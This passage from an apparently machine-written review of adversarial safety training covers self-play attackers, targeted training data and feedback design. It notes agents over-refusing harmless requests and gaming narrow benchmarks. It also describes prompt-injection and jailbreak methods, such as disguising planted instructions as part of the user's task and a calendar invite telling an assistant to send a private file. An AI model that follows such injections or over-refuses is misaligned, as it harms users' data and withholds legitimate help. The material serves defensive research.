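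Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of variety in the attacks. They divided attacks into 120 strategies by combining 12 categories of harm with 10 styles, such as role play or false claims of authority. In the last 15 training steps, MAGIC's attacker used 46% of these strategies and DACE's used 88%.

The difference is smaller when measured by how evenly the attackers used their strategies. Yu and colleagues report a Shannon entropy of 3.38 for MAGIC and 3.46 for DACE, equivalent to using about 29 and 32 strategies equally often. DACE's attacker tried many more strategies but still relied mostly on a limited number. The strategy labels also came from different sources, since DACE's attacker outputs its own label while the researchers classified MAGIC's attacks afterwards. Lost variety may well have weakened MAGIC's attacker, but overfitting to its own defender could also have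 contributed.

DACE counters the loss with a bonus for using uncommon strategies. For each new attack, it calculates how much the attack would raise the entropy of the stored collection, then divides by the largest increase any strategy could give. The rarest strategy gets a bonus of about 1, and a strategy that would lower the entropy gets none. Failed attacks get half the bonus. When Yu and colleagues removed the bonus, the attacker's coverage of the 120 strategies fell to 34.7%.

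In early experiments at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained it against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single strategy would work on all of them. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to search for weaknesses specific to each defender.

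Updating the defender also helps keep attacks varied. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a frozen defender settled on a few themes, while self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning. But MAGIC also updated its defender, so this is not always enough to keep attacks varied. A developer could use several defenders and also reward unusual strategies, since the two approaches work in different ways.

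### How many rounds help

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports a rare measurement of self-play continued past its best point. The project trained agents to resist manipulation while the scenarios changed and the attacker gained experience. The attack success rate rose from 40.0% after the fifth iteration to 45.0% after the seventh, and the rate at which agents verified what they should have checked fell from 25.2% to 20.4%.

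This could be an early sign of decline, but the test was small. The reported attack success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of 40 cases, so the increase would be only two cases. The comparison without any adaptation is more convincing because the difference is larger (62.5% against 40.0%). Training with a weaker attacker gave 52.5%, so the quality of the attacks seems to matter as well as their novelty.

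The result also depends on what the defender learns from. In the experiments with CoER, six different attackers succeeded between 0.18% and 0.47% of the time against the finished defender. When the researchers kept reinforcement learning but left out the defender's supervised training, the same attackers succeeded between 15.1% and 31.3% of the time. Both sets of rates count only runs in which the defender reached the injected content. The defender may need to be shown the right response before it can fix a weakness that a strong attacker exposes.

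### Attacks outside the training game

The new attacks in self-play are limited to those the attacker can write. DACE's defender trained only on single-message attacks. In the multi-message test described earlier, where the attacker tried ten strategies per request, it still failed on 79.1% of requests. Each strategy worked 37.5% of the time on average, down from 50.7% before training. The average was 43.0% for MAGIC and 50.4% for Self-RedTeam, which had hardly improved on this measure.

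If every strategy had the same independent 37.5% chance of success, at least one of the ten would have worked on about 99% of requests. The actual figure was 20 points lower, so the defender must have been much more robust on some requests than on others. Training may have made little difference on some requests, even though the defender improved on average.

The defender improved more against single-message attacks that it had not trained on, though it was still far from secure. Yu and colleagues tested it with five such automated attack methods, which succeeded 44% to 75% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 10% to 43% of the time against the trained model.

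Changing only how an attack is presented can get it past a defence. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 prompt injections so that the planted instruction looked like a normal part of the user's task. They kept the attacker's goal, the location of the text and the tool the attacker tried to misuse the same. Attack success rates against three existing defences rose from 6% to 21%, from 8% to 54% and from 15% to 33%.

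Yang and colleagues then built an attacker that looks for this kind of weakness. A language model proposes attacks, and a search algorithm records which ones work and how long the defender takes to go wrong after reading them. The search favours attacks with a high success rate and a long delay, but still tries some that it has rarely tested. The records carry over from round to round, so the search moves away from attacks that the defender has learned to resist. The model that proposes attacks never changes, so adapting this way takes less compute than training an attacker. When the defender was trained on these attacks, the success rate of attacks against it fell from 36.4% to 4.2% over three benchmarks.

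Adversarial training in the board game Go gives reason for caution about such low figures. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues reported that Go programs still lost to newly trained adversaries after several rounds of adversarial training. The programs had improved against the attackers used in their training, but a new attacker trained against the finished program could find its remaining weaknesses.

Few of the language-model results above come from an equally hard test. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but its training ended before GPT-5.6 was available to practise on. A developer could get closer to the Go experiment by freezing the finished defender and training a new attacker against it, preferably from a different starting model. If that attacker soon finds attacks that work, the defender still has weaknesses that the self-play attacker missed, and the developer can use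 those attacks in the next round of training.

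## Choosing training cases from a model's known weaknesses

After an attacker finds attacks that still work, the developer has to turn them into training data. Training only on the few prompts that succeeded may teach the model little beyond those prompts, so the developer generates many variants that target the same weaknesses. An adapting attacker generates some of these variants automatically.

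Targeting a known weakness greatly reduces the sampling needed when that weakness is rare. There is less evidence that targeted data makes a model harder to attack than the same amount of varied data would. In the closest thing to a controlled test, targeted data greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests but did not lower the attack success rate.

### From a failure to a training set

Suppose a model resists planted instructions in web pages but sometimes follows them in calendar invitations. A developer could fix this in five steps.

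1. Find attacks that work on the current model, and repeat each one enough times to estimate how often it succeeds.
2. Group the failures by cause. The developer changes one feature of an attack at a time, such as the location of the instruction, its wording or its goal. If moving the instruction from an invitation to an email stops the attack, the location is probably part of the cause.
3. Generate variants that keep the suspected cause and change everything else. Set some aside for testing, preferably including some written by a different model.
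4. Train on the other variants with the right response, along with similar-looking harmless cases and some old attacks to prevent forgetting.
5. Test the new model on the held-out variants, other classes of attack and ordinary tasks.

Grouping attacks is the hardest step because attacks that look alike can work for different reasons. If training on half of a group does not make the held-out half less successful, the group probably mixes several causes, or the model has memorised the training prompts.

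*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the search for failures. One language model writes a test, the target model responds, and a third model judges the result. CART records the average risk score for each category of risk. It covers the categories broadly at first, then focuses more on those that have produced serious failures. It chooses between categories by Thompson sampling, the method DACE uses to pick attacks for replay.

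For every model with a baseline, this search found a higher failure rate than replaying a fixed set of prompts. That rate does not estimate how often the model fails in normal use, because the software deliberately returns to weak areas. The choice of models to write and judge the tests also affected which failures the search found. CART does not retrain the target model, and the experiments do not show whether training on its findings would improve robustness. Developers can reuse the findings as regression tests, rerun after each change to a model.

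### The arithmetic of rare weaknesses

If a weakness appears in a fraction q of random attacks, a developer needs about 3/q random attacks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (the rule of three). If it appears in one attack in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000.

One example is rarely enough for training. On average, a developer needs 100/q random attacks to collect 100 examples.

| How often the weakness appears | Random attacks for a 95% chance of one example | Average number of random attacks for 100 examples |
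|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000,000 |

Once a search has found the weakness, the developer can generate variants directly. If half of them work, 100 useful examples take about 200 attempts, whether the weakness was common or rare. Finding the first example may still take many attempts, so most of the guaranteed reduction in attempts comes after it has been found.

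Random training data also contains few examples of a rare weakness. With 64 random attacks in each batch, a weakness that one in 1,000 attacks exposes would appear about once every 16 batches. Fixing it would lower the success rate of random attacks by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the developer needs to measure that weakness separately.

### Targeted and random data at the same budget

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides the closest test of targeting at a fixed budget. The Qwen Team looked for gaps in safety data with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, including types of harmful request.

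The researchers ran a sample of existing safety data through the model Qwen3-8B and looked for safety-related features that the data did not activate. For each of these target features, a language model wrote a direct request from a short description, then rewrote it in disguised forms. The training response was a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. The researchers kept an example only if it activated the intended feature, and the finished data covered 99.74% of the target features.

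They then trained copies of the model on 50,000 general instructions and various amounts of safety data. The accuracy column below gives equal weight to resisting harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

| Safety data added | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
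| 4,000 existing, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 40,000 existing examples | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 safety examples in total, replacing the random synthetic data with targeted data raised accuracy by 5.75 percentage points. All the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. The rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with about 200 attack prompts and 200 harmless ones. If so, attacks succeeded on only eight more prompts, which could be chance, but the model refused 31 fewer harmless requests, which probably is not.

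The model trained on 120,000 existing examples did about as well as the one trained on 8,000 examples that included targeted data. Targeting therefore seems more efficient here, but it was not necessary to reach this accuracy. The 40,000-example model did worse overall than the 8,000-example model because it refused more harmless requests, so adding ordinary data does not reliably help.

This experiment targeted gaps in the training data, which may differ from weaknesses in the model. A model may already respond safely to requests that activate a feature missing from its safety data. The targeted examples also covered more features than the random ones, so greater variety could explain some or all of the benefit.

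The researchers used the same kind of feature to produce rare failures for reinforcement learning. Their example was a model that occasionally repeats itself endlessly, but so rarely that a group of rollouts usually contains no example to learn from. They therefore strengthened a feature linked to repetition while generating one rollout in each group, so that training could penalise the result. An earlier attempt to produce better responses this way had failed, because strengthening a feature was not enough to make the model reason correctly. Inducing a failure is easier, and the response does not need to be well written because the model learns to avoid it.

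### What a second search finds

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to find a model's failures, trained the model on them, then searched again. They organised attacks in a grid of ten types of harm and ten styles of attack. At each step, a language model rewrote a stored prompt to fit another cell. A judge compared the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the prompt already in that cell, and the software kept whichever prompt caused the more harmful response. The search favoured cells where its current attacks were weak.

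The researchers ran this search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They trained the model on refusals to 1,200 of them and kept the other 300 for testing.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of the same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of a different automated attack, on a public benchmark | 14% | 0% |
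| Success of prompts from a new search against the model | 92% | 39% |
| Accuracy on school maths | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 41.2% | 40.5% |

Only one or two of the 300 held-out attack prompts still worked after training, but a new search filled the grid with prompts that worked 39% of the time. The held-out prompts all came from searches against the original model, so they mostly tested weaknesses that the training data also covered. The new search could look for weaknesses that remained after training. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to help, but they reported only one.

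The drop from 92% to 39% is strong evidence that training on discovered failures can help. The study did not include another copy trained on 1,200 ordinary safety examples, so the result does not show whether targeting was responsible. All the new training data consisted of refusals, but the researchers did not directly measure how often the trained model refused harmless requests. A model that scores responses for helpfulness rated the trained version slightly lower.

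Another of their experiments gives developers a better reason to search the model they want to improve. Prompts found by attacking Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time, and those found against Vicuna 7B worked 3% of the time. Prompts found against Llama 2-chat worked on the other two models about two thirds of the time. A developer who borrows attacks found on a weaker model may therefore be training on prompts that their own model already resists. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that the search method also helped improve the safety of Llama 3.

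### Generalising from one observed attack

A developer who sees a new attack in use may have only one example. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a defence can generalise from so little, giving the defender one or a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised the strategy in an example, then applied it to different harmful requests to generate 1,000 attempts per strategy. If a weakness appears in one of every 1,000 random attacks, collecting 1,000 examples of it by random sampling would take about a million attacks.

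They compared five ways of using this data, including rules that match suspicious text and extra instructions for the main model. The best method fine-tuned a separate classifier to block harmful prompts before they reach the main model. After fine-tuning on one example of each attack strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of them. The classifier blocked few additional harmless requests.

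The text-matching rules did well on attacks close to the examples but lost more of their effect than the other method did on the altered versions. Testing only on close copies would have understated the difference between the two methods. Generating more variants from each observed attack improved the defence substantially.

These results support generating variants from a few failures, but they apply to a filter in front of the model. The main model's weights did not change, so an attack that got past the filter would reach the same model as before. A classifier also has an easier task, since it only has to recognise a bad prompt, while the main model must respond well to every prompt. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and all of them were variations on strategies the defender had already seen.

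### Automated researchers and specified failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used targeted feedback to choose the training method as well as the data. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, tried to fix each of ten types of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception, in small open-weight models. In each attempt, an agent read earlier results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score to use in its next attempt.

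The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The researchers combined these values with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement, so an agent could not score well by improving results on only the easiest benchmark. For example, closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another gives an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%.

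The agents knew which benchmarks they were improving but could not see the test questions. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified any method that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, maths or following instructions. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

The researchers also ran tests that the agents had not optimised for. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method improved on the original model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also improved results on almost every test with Petri, a tool that plays out adversarial scenarios over one or more turns. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

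These methods did better than the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers, but the researchers could not test and revise their proposals. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether agents are more capable than people, but it does show what a search with repeated, specific feedback can achieve.

Methods that scored higher on the benchmark did not always improve the model more. On prompt injection, the original model had a Petri score of 8.7, where lower is safer. A method near the middle of the rankings reduced this to 2.5, while the top method reduced it to 2.1. On deception, the middle and top methods did about equally well. The researchers tested only four methods for each failure, so they could not tell whether improvement had stopped or only slowed.

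In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had chosen the data using the same kind of Petri test that measured the result, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests.

Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Their methods may also have damaged abilities they did not measure, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The blog version of their report had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title covers only well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

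### The case against targeting

The same project provides some of the best evidence that targeting can be too narrow. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so the model got worse on one and barely improved on the other.

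The researchers repeated this test with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. Some methods also raised scores by making the model refuse more often. The researchers rejected methods that left the model answering fewer than 58% of harmless requests, and the share fell as low as 6%. A developer who fixes one failure at a time could be misled in the same way by a test set that covers only one version of the failure.

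Several types of failure could be fixed together without trade-offs between them. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 attempts improved on all ten types. Fixing failures conflicted mainly with helpfulness. Of the 73 rejected attempts, 69 refused too many harmless requests, and one of these scored more than twice as high on safety as the best attempt that passed.

Another objection is that a search finds only what its categories describe. Samvelyan and colleagues fixed their ten types of harm and ten styles in advance, so an attack outside the grid might never appear. *Qwen-Scope* relied on features that the autoencoder had separated and that a language model had described well enough for their relevance to safety to be recognised. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed abstractive red-teaming, a more flexible approach that searches for categories of user request that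 reliably cause failures instead of starting with fixed categories. It still depends on a judge that can recognise the failures.

Broad data may also be a better choice when a model has many small weaknesses. Suppose it has 1,000 weaknesses that don't overlap, and each appears in one random attack in 10,000. About 10% of random attacks would then succeed, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about 300 successes from roughly 260 different weaknesses. A targeted approach would require investigating each of those weaknesses and generating variants for it, while a broad approach would train on the whole sample at once. Targeting is more attractive when a few causes account for many failures, or when one rare failure would be especially harmful.

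Better data may not help much if the training method is the main limitation. Chen and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, agents that could construct any examples closed 4.5% of the gap, while agents restricted to public datasets closed 6.0%. Adding a term that trained the model to match a frozen copy of itself raised the result to 18.7%, and allowing any method raised it to 26.4%. Each condition had only one run, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% may be chance. The larger differences suggest a developer should try another training method before spending heavily on more specialised examples.

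### Separating targeting from novelty and variety

Targeted attacks are usually new and often cover a wider range of situations than the old training set. A developer could isolate the effect of targeting itself by training copies of the same model on equal numbers of attacks chosen in different ways.

| Attacks used for training | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Old attacks the model already resists | The effect of repetition |
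| New attacks chosen at random | Whether new attacks help more than old ones |
| New attacks spread evenly across many categories | Whether greater variety adds to the benefit |
| Variants of another model's weaknesses | Whether searching for failures helps, even on a different model |
| Variants of this model's weaknesses | Whether it matters that the failures belong to this model |

The last two rows are the most direct test of targeting. A developer could start with two versions of a model that have different weaknesses, build a training set for each, and train copies of both versions on both sets. If targeting matters, each version should improve more when trained on the set built for it. The sets would need to be equally varied and have the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

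Wallace, Williams and colleagues came close to making this comparison in their 20-round experiment, where examples that fooled the retrained model were slightly more useful than examples that fooled the original one. But the task was understanding short passages, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks or prompt injections.

The same method could test *Qwen-Scope*'s approach. One training set would target features missing from the existing safety data, and another would target an equally wide range of features the data already covers. If both worked equally well, variety would be the better explanation for the improvement.

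Every copy should face the same held-out attacks and harmless requests, as well as a newly trained attacker. The developer should also count the computation spent finding weaknesses when reporting results, because it could have been used for more random data. To distinguish a 2% attack success rate from a 1% rate, a developer would need about 2,300 independent attempts against each copy, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

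## What the feedback tells the model

After choosing which attacks to train on, a developer has to decide how much to tell the model about each failure. The feedback can be a single pass-or-fail bit or a paragraph explaining which rule the model broke and why. In maths and coding, more informative feedback often makes training faster. In safety training, its clearest benefit so far is that models stay more useful. There is less evidence that it makes them harder to attack.

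### One failure, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's calendar invitations. One invitation contains a planted instruction to send a private file to an outside address. The assistant writes a good summary but also sends the file.

| Feedback | What the developer supplies | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | A fail | Makes the whole response less probable, including the good summary |
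| Graded score | 0 for sending the file, more for asking the user first | Separates bad responses from worse ones |
| Location of the fault | The step where the assistant sent the email | Makes that step less probable and mostly leaves the summary alone |
| Corrected response | The same summary, with no email | Makes the corrected response more probable |
| Broken rule, with reasons | Invitations are material to summarise, and only the user can ask for a file to be sent | None until the developer turns the text into a training signal |

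A pass/fail result carries one bit of information on average when the model fails half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it fails once in 100 attempts. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a response fails, it penalises the summary as much as the email. Successful responses also contain the summary, so its rewards and penalties largely cancel out, but only over many rollouts.

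A graded score lets the model learn from a group in which every rollout failed. If seven assistants send the file and score 0, while one drafts the email but asks the user first and scores 0.4, the cautious one gets an advantage of +2.65. A score of 0.1 would give it the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The size of the grade matters only when a group contains at least three different scores.

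To locate the fault, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the model itself. After the model has responded, they add the feedback to the prompt and recalculate the probability of each token in the original response. A token's advantage is

log(probability with the feedback / probability without it).

If the feedback lowers the probability of starting the email from 0.4 to 0.02, that token gets an advantage of −3.0, while a word in the summary that goes from 0.50 to 0.49 gets only −0.02. In one of the researchers' examples, a model wrote code to list the numbers from 1 to n and then received feedback to leave out n. The recalculated probabilities changed mainly in the part of the code that set the end of the range.

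The model could learn too narrow a lesson from a corrected response, such as never sending email while summarising invitations. An explanation of the rule could also help with web pages and documents, if the model learns to apply it there.

### Revising a flawed answer

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests whether models can use detailed feedback, which is worth knowing before training on it. A model inserted errors, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, into answers to 500 difficult prompts. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the flawed answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

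| Feedback | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Compared with no feedback, saying only that a problem existed increased the share of cases resolved by about 3–10 percentage points. Naming the problem increased it by 6–17 points, and explaining the fix by 9–32 points. The small model gained more points because it had more errors left to fix. As a share of the errors each model missed without feedback, the gains were similar. Explaining the fix removed about 68% of these errors for the large model and 62% for the small one, while saying only that a problem existed removed 25% and 20%.

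The researchers also tested feedback from real conversations, which raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because human annotators agreed less with the automated judge on the real conversations (0.24) than on the inserted errors (0.81). On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Both tests show that models can use detailed feedback to repair an answer when the feedback is in their context. The models' weights did not change, so the tests do not show whether training on the feedback would prevent the same mistake next time.

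### Turning a critique into a lasting change

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with written critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The simplest method put the critique in the prompt, let the model try again, and rewarded both attempts. This made the model better at revising but hardly improved its first answers. On a set of logic puzzles, first-attempt accuracy was 35%, compared with 37% for ordinary GRPO without critiques.

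Two other methods worked much better. One trained the model to give its revised answer in response to the original prompt, with the critique removed, and reached 80% on the same puzzles. The other trained the model to predict the critique as well as solve the puzzle, and reached 88%. The benefit was smaller on competition maths, where accuracy rose from 53% with GRPO to 55% and 57%. When the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, the model that learned from its revisions did worse.

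The method that trains on revisions compares each revision's reward with the average reward of the first attempts. If all eight first attempts send the private file and a critique then leads to a safe revision, that revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1. The model can therefore learn from an attack that always succeeds, which ordinary GRPO cannot do with a pass/fail reward. If all eight first attempts are already safe, a safe revision gets an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so a better critique adds nothing to training on that attack.

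Removing the critique before training also matters for safety. In *SafeBranch* (2026), agents learned from actions a critic had helped to repair. When the critic's advice stayed in the training prompts, the agents came to depend on it. Tested without a critic, they scored 4 to 15 percentage points lower on the main safety measure than agents trained on otherwise identical data with the advice removed.

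### Comparisons at equal compute

Song and colleagues' critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model that received its feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the critic's greater knowledge. Running such a large critic also takes extra computation.

In a fairer comparison, Hübotter and colleagues gave their method and GRPO five hours each on the same hardware, using science questions and tasks that required choosing the right software tool. Their method reached an average accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and did better in seven of the ten combinations of model and subject. When an attempt failed, the researchers used one of the model's own successful answers to the same question as feedback, rather than a written critique.

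*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a similar result. With the same number of samples, training a model on its own revisions gave a higher average maths score than GRPO. Doubling GRPO's number of samples raised its average only from 51.7% to 52.3%, which was still lower. The self-revision method also started from pass/fail results, so both comparisons show that a developer can get more out of a pass/fail signal. They provide less evidence about what an outside critique adds.

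Programming is a better test of added information because a failed program produces an error message. Using these messages, Hübotter and colleagues' method solved 48.8% of competition problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It needed only a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) found that critiques combined with numerical rewards worked better than numerical rewards alone on eight reasoning tasks.

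Part of the benefit in programming came from knowing where the fault was, and part from the content of the feedback. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into one number for each response, their method lost some of its lead but still beat GRPO. Training with error messages alone gave 39.9% accuracy, training with the model's own correct solutions gave 42.6%, and using both gave 48.3%. Adding the failed attempt to both lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the model became more likely to repeat what it had already tried.

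The model also has to be capable enough to interpret the feedback. The method was only slightly better than GRPO for the smallest Qwen3 models and worse for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Detailed feedback is not always necessary, however. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested agents in five simple environments. Agents that received a single bit per episode, indicating whether anything dangerous had happened, reached the same final result as agents told which step was dangerous, though sometimes one round later. An agent that can try a short task repeatedly may be able to work out which step was at fault. None of the experiments in this comparison trained models to resist jailbreaks or prompt injections, so the benefit of detailed feedback could be larger or smaller there.

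### Teaching rules and grading answers

OpenAI introduced two methods in 2024 that use written rules in safety training. Rule-based rewards divide a policy into separate clauses and score responses against them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, trains a model to reason about the policy before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the supervised stage of deliberative alignment.

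1. The developer adds the policy to a safety-related prompt and tells a model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A judge model that can also read the policy discards unsafe answers.
4. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it.

Reinforcement learning follows. In refusal training, the reward depends on whether the model correctly refused or complied. Yuan and colleagues replaced this with safe-completions, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. A judge gives each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

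r = h × s.

This formula is meant for harmful requests, but a developer could apply it to the calendar example. Sending the file would earn 0, no matter how good the summary was. Refusing to read the invitations might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. A full summary that ignored the planted instruction would earn 1. One weakness is that the formula can reward a borderline response more than a refusal. If the assistant drafted the email and the judge gave the draft 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, the draft would earn 0.45, more than twice as much as the refusal. The safety judge has to be strict enough to prevent this.

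Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with the same amount of safe-completion training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the others. It was also more helpful. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and safe alternatives where the refusal-trained model simply refused.

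Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy agreed with the general pattern. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%; the rest were ties. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

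This comparison does not isolate the effect of the graded reward, because safe-completion training also changed the example responses to include full answers, partial answers and refusals. It also does not test training with written rules against training without them, since the refusal-trained model's recipe resembled o4-mini's and so probably included written rules too. The prompts came from ordinary use, and the researchers did not search for new attacks on either model.

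Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 on questions about dangerous biology. Among unsafe responses, the share that posed a moderate or high risk of harm fell from 42.7% for o3 to 14.7% for GPT-5. This is a large improvement, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

A newer method, *RUBAS* (2026), applies detailed grading to agents. Each training case has its own rubric, which covers the agent's reasoning and use of tools as well as its final response. The training set contains 2,000 harmful cases, 235 ambiguous ones and 118 harmless ones. The model still receives a single number for each rollout, so the rubric can make the score more accurate but does not identify which step lost points.

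### More information or more caution

When a detailed explanation seems to make a model safer, any warning might have had the same effect. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that predicts the outcome of an agent's proposed action. If the predicted outcome is too risky, the system blocks the action and sends the agent an explanation, and the agent proposes another action.

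The researchers removed the explanations, replaced them with unrelated text, or corrupted the important words, each time keeping the verdict on whether the action was risky. In another test they also reversed the verdict, and in a third they replaced the prediction with the result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment. The table shows scores out of 100 for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on digital office tasks.

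| Feedback to the agent | Following safety rules | Completing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions and explanations | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Correct verdict format, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed verdict and explanation | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent followed the safety rules slightly better with unrelated explanations than with real ones, but it completed fewer tasks. Reversing the verdict gave the highest safety score, probably because the agent completed almost no tasks and so had few chances to break a rule. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also scored higher on safety and lower on task completion when its explanations were empty, unrelated or corrupted. Both scores fell for Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, so the content of the explanations seems to have helped that model stay safe.

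For Qwen and GLM, much of the safety benefit seems to have come from the verdict, the blocking and the caution they produced. The explanation mainly helped the agent find another way to finish its task. Safe-completions also improved helpfulness more than safety, and in the *Qwen-Scope* experiment, targeted data reduced refusals of harmless requests without lowering the attack success rate. These experiments are very different, but they all suggest that more specific feedback helps a model avoid unnecessary refusals more than it helps the model resist attacks.

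Zhao and colleagues did not train the agents, so their result may not apply to training. A developer could check by training one copy of a model on real critiques and another on the same critiques randomly reassigned to different failures, with the same number of rollouts for each copy. If both copies resisted held-out attacks equally well and refused equally few harmless requests, the information in the critiques would not explain any improvement.

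### When the feedback is wrong

Detailed feedback can do more damage than a pass/fail result if it is wrong. A mistaken fail discourages one response, while a mistaken rule could affect every case it covers. For example, a model taught to ignore everything in a calendar invitation that sounds like an instruction could miss a request for guests to bring identification.

Automated judges make such mistakes more often on errors that a model fixes only with feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where a revision made with feedback had fixed the error and one made without it had not, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time for the large model's answers with inserted errors, and only 34% of the time for that model's answers in real conversations. The judge often preferred stylistic improvements. A developer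 who used these preferences as a reward would often train the model to keep its errors.

The researchers then used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the small model's revisions. Gemini identified the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it would have needed feedback. A model that judges its own training may therefore be least reliable on the weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed.

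A wrong verdict can also make an agent less careful. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, an agent asked for a prediction before filing a compliance report. The predicted risk was zero, and the agent cited this as a reason to go ahead. The benchmark's evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

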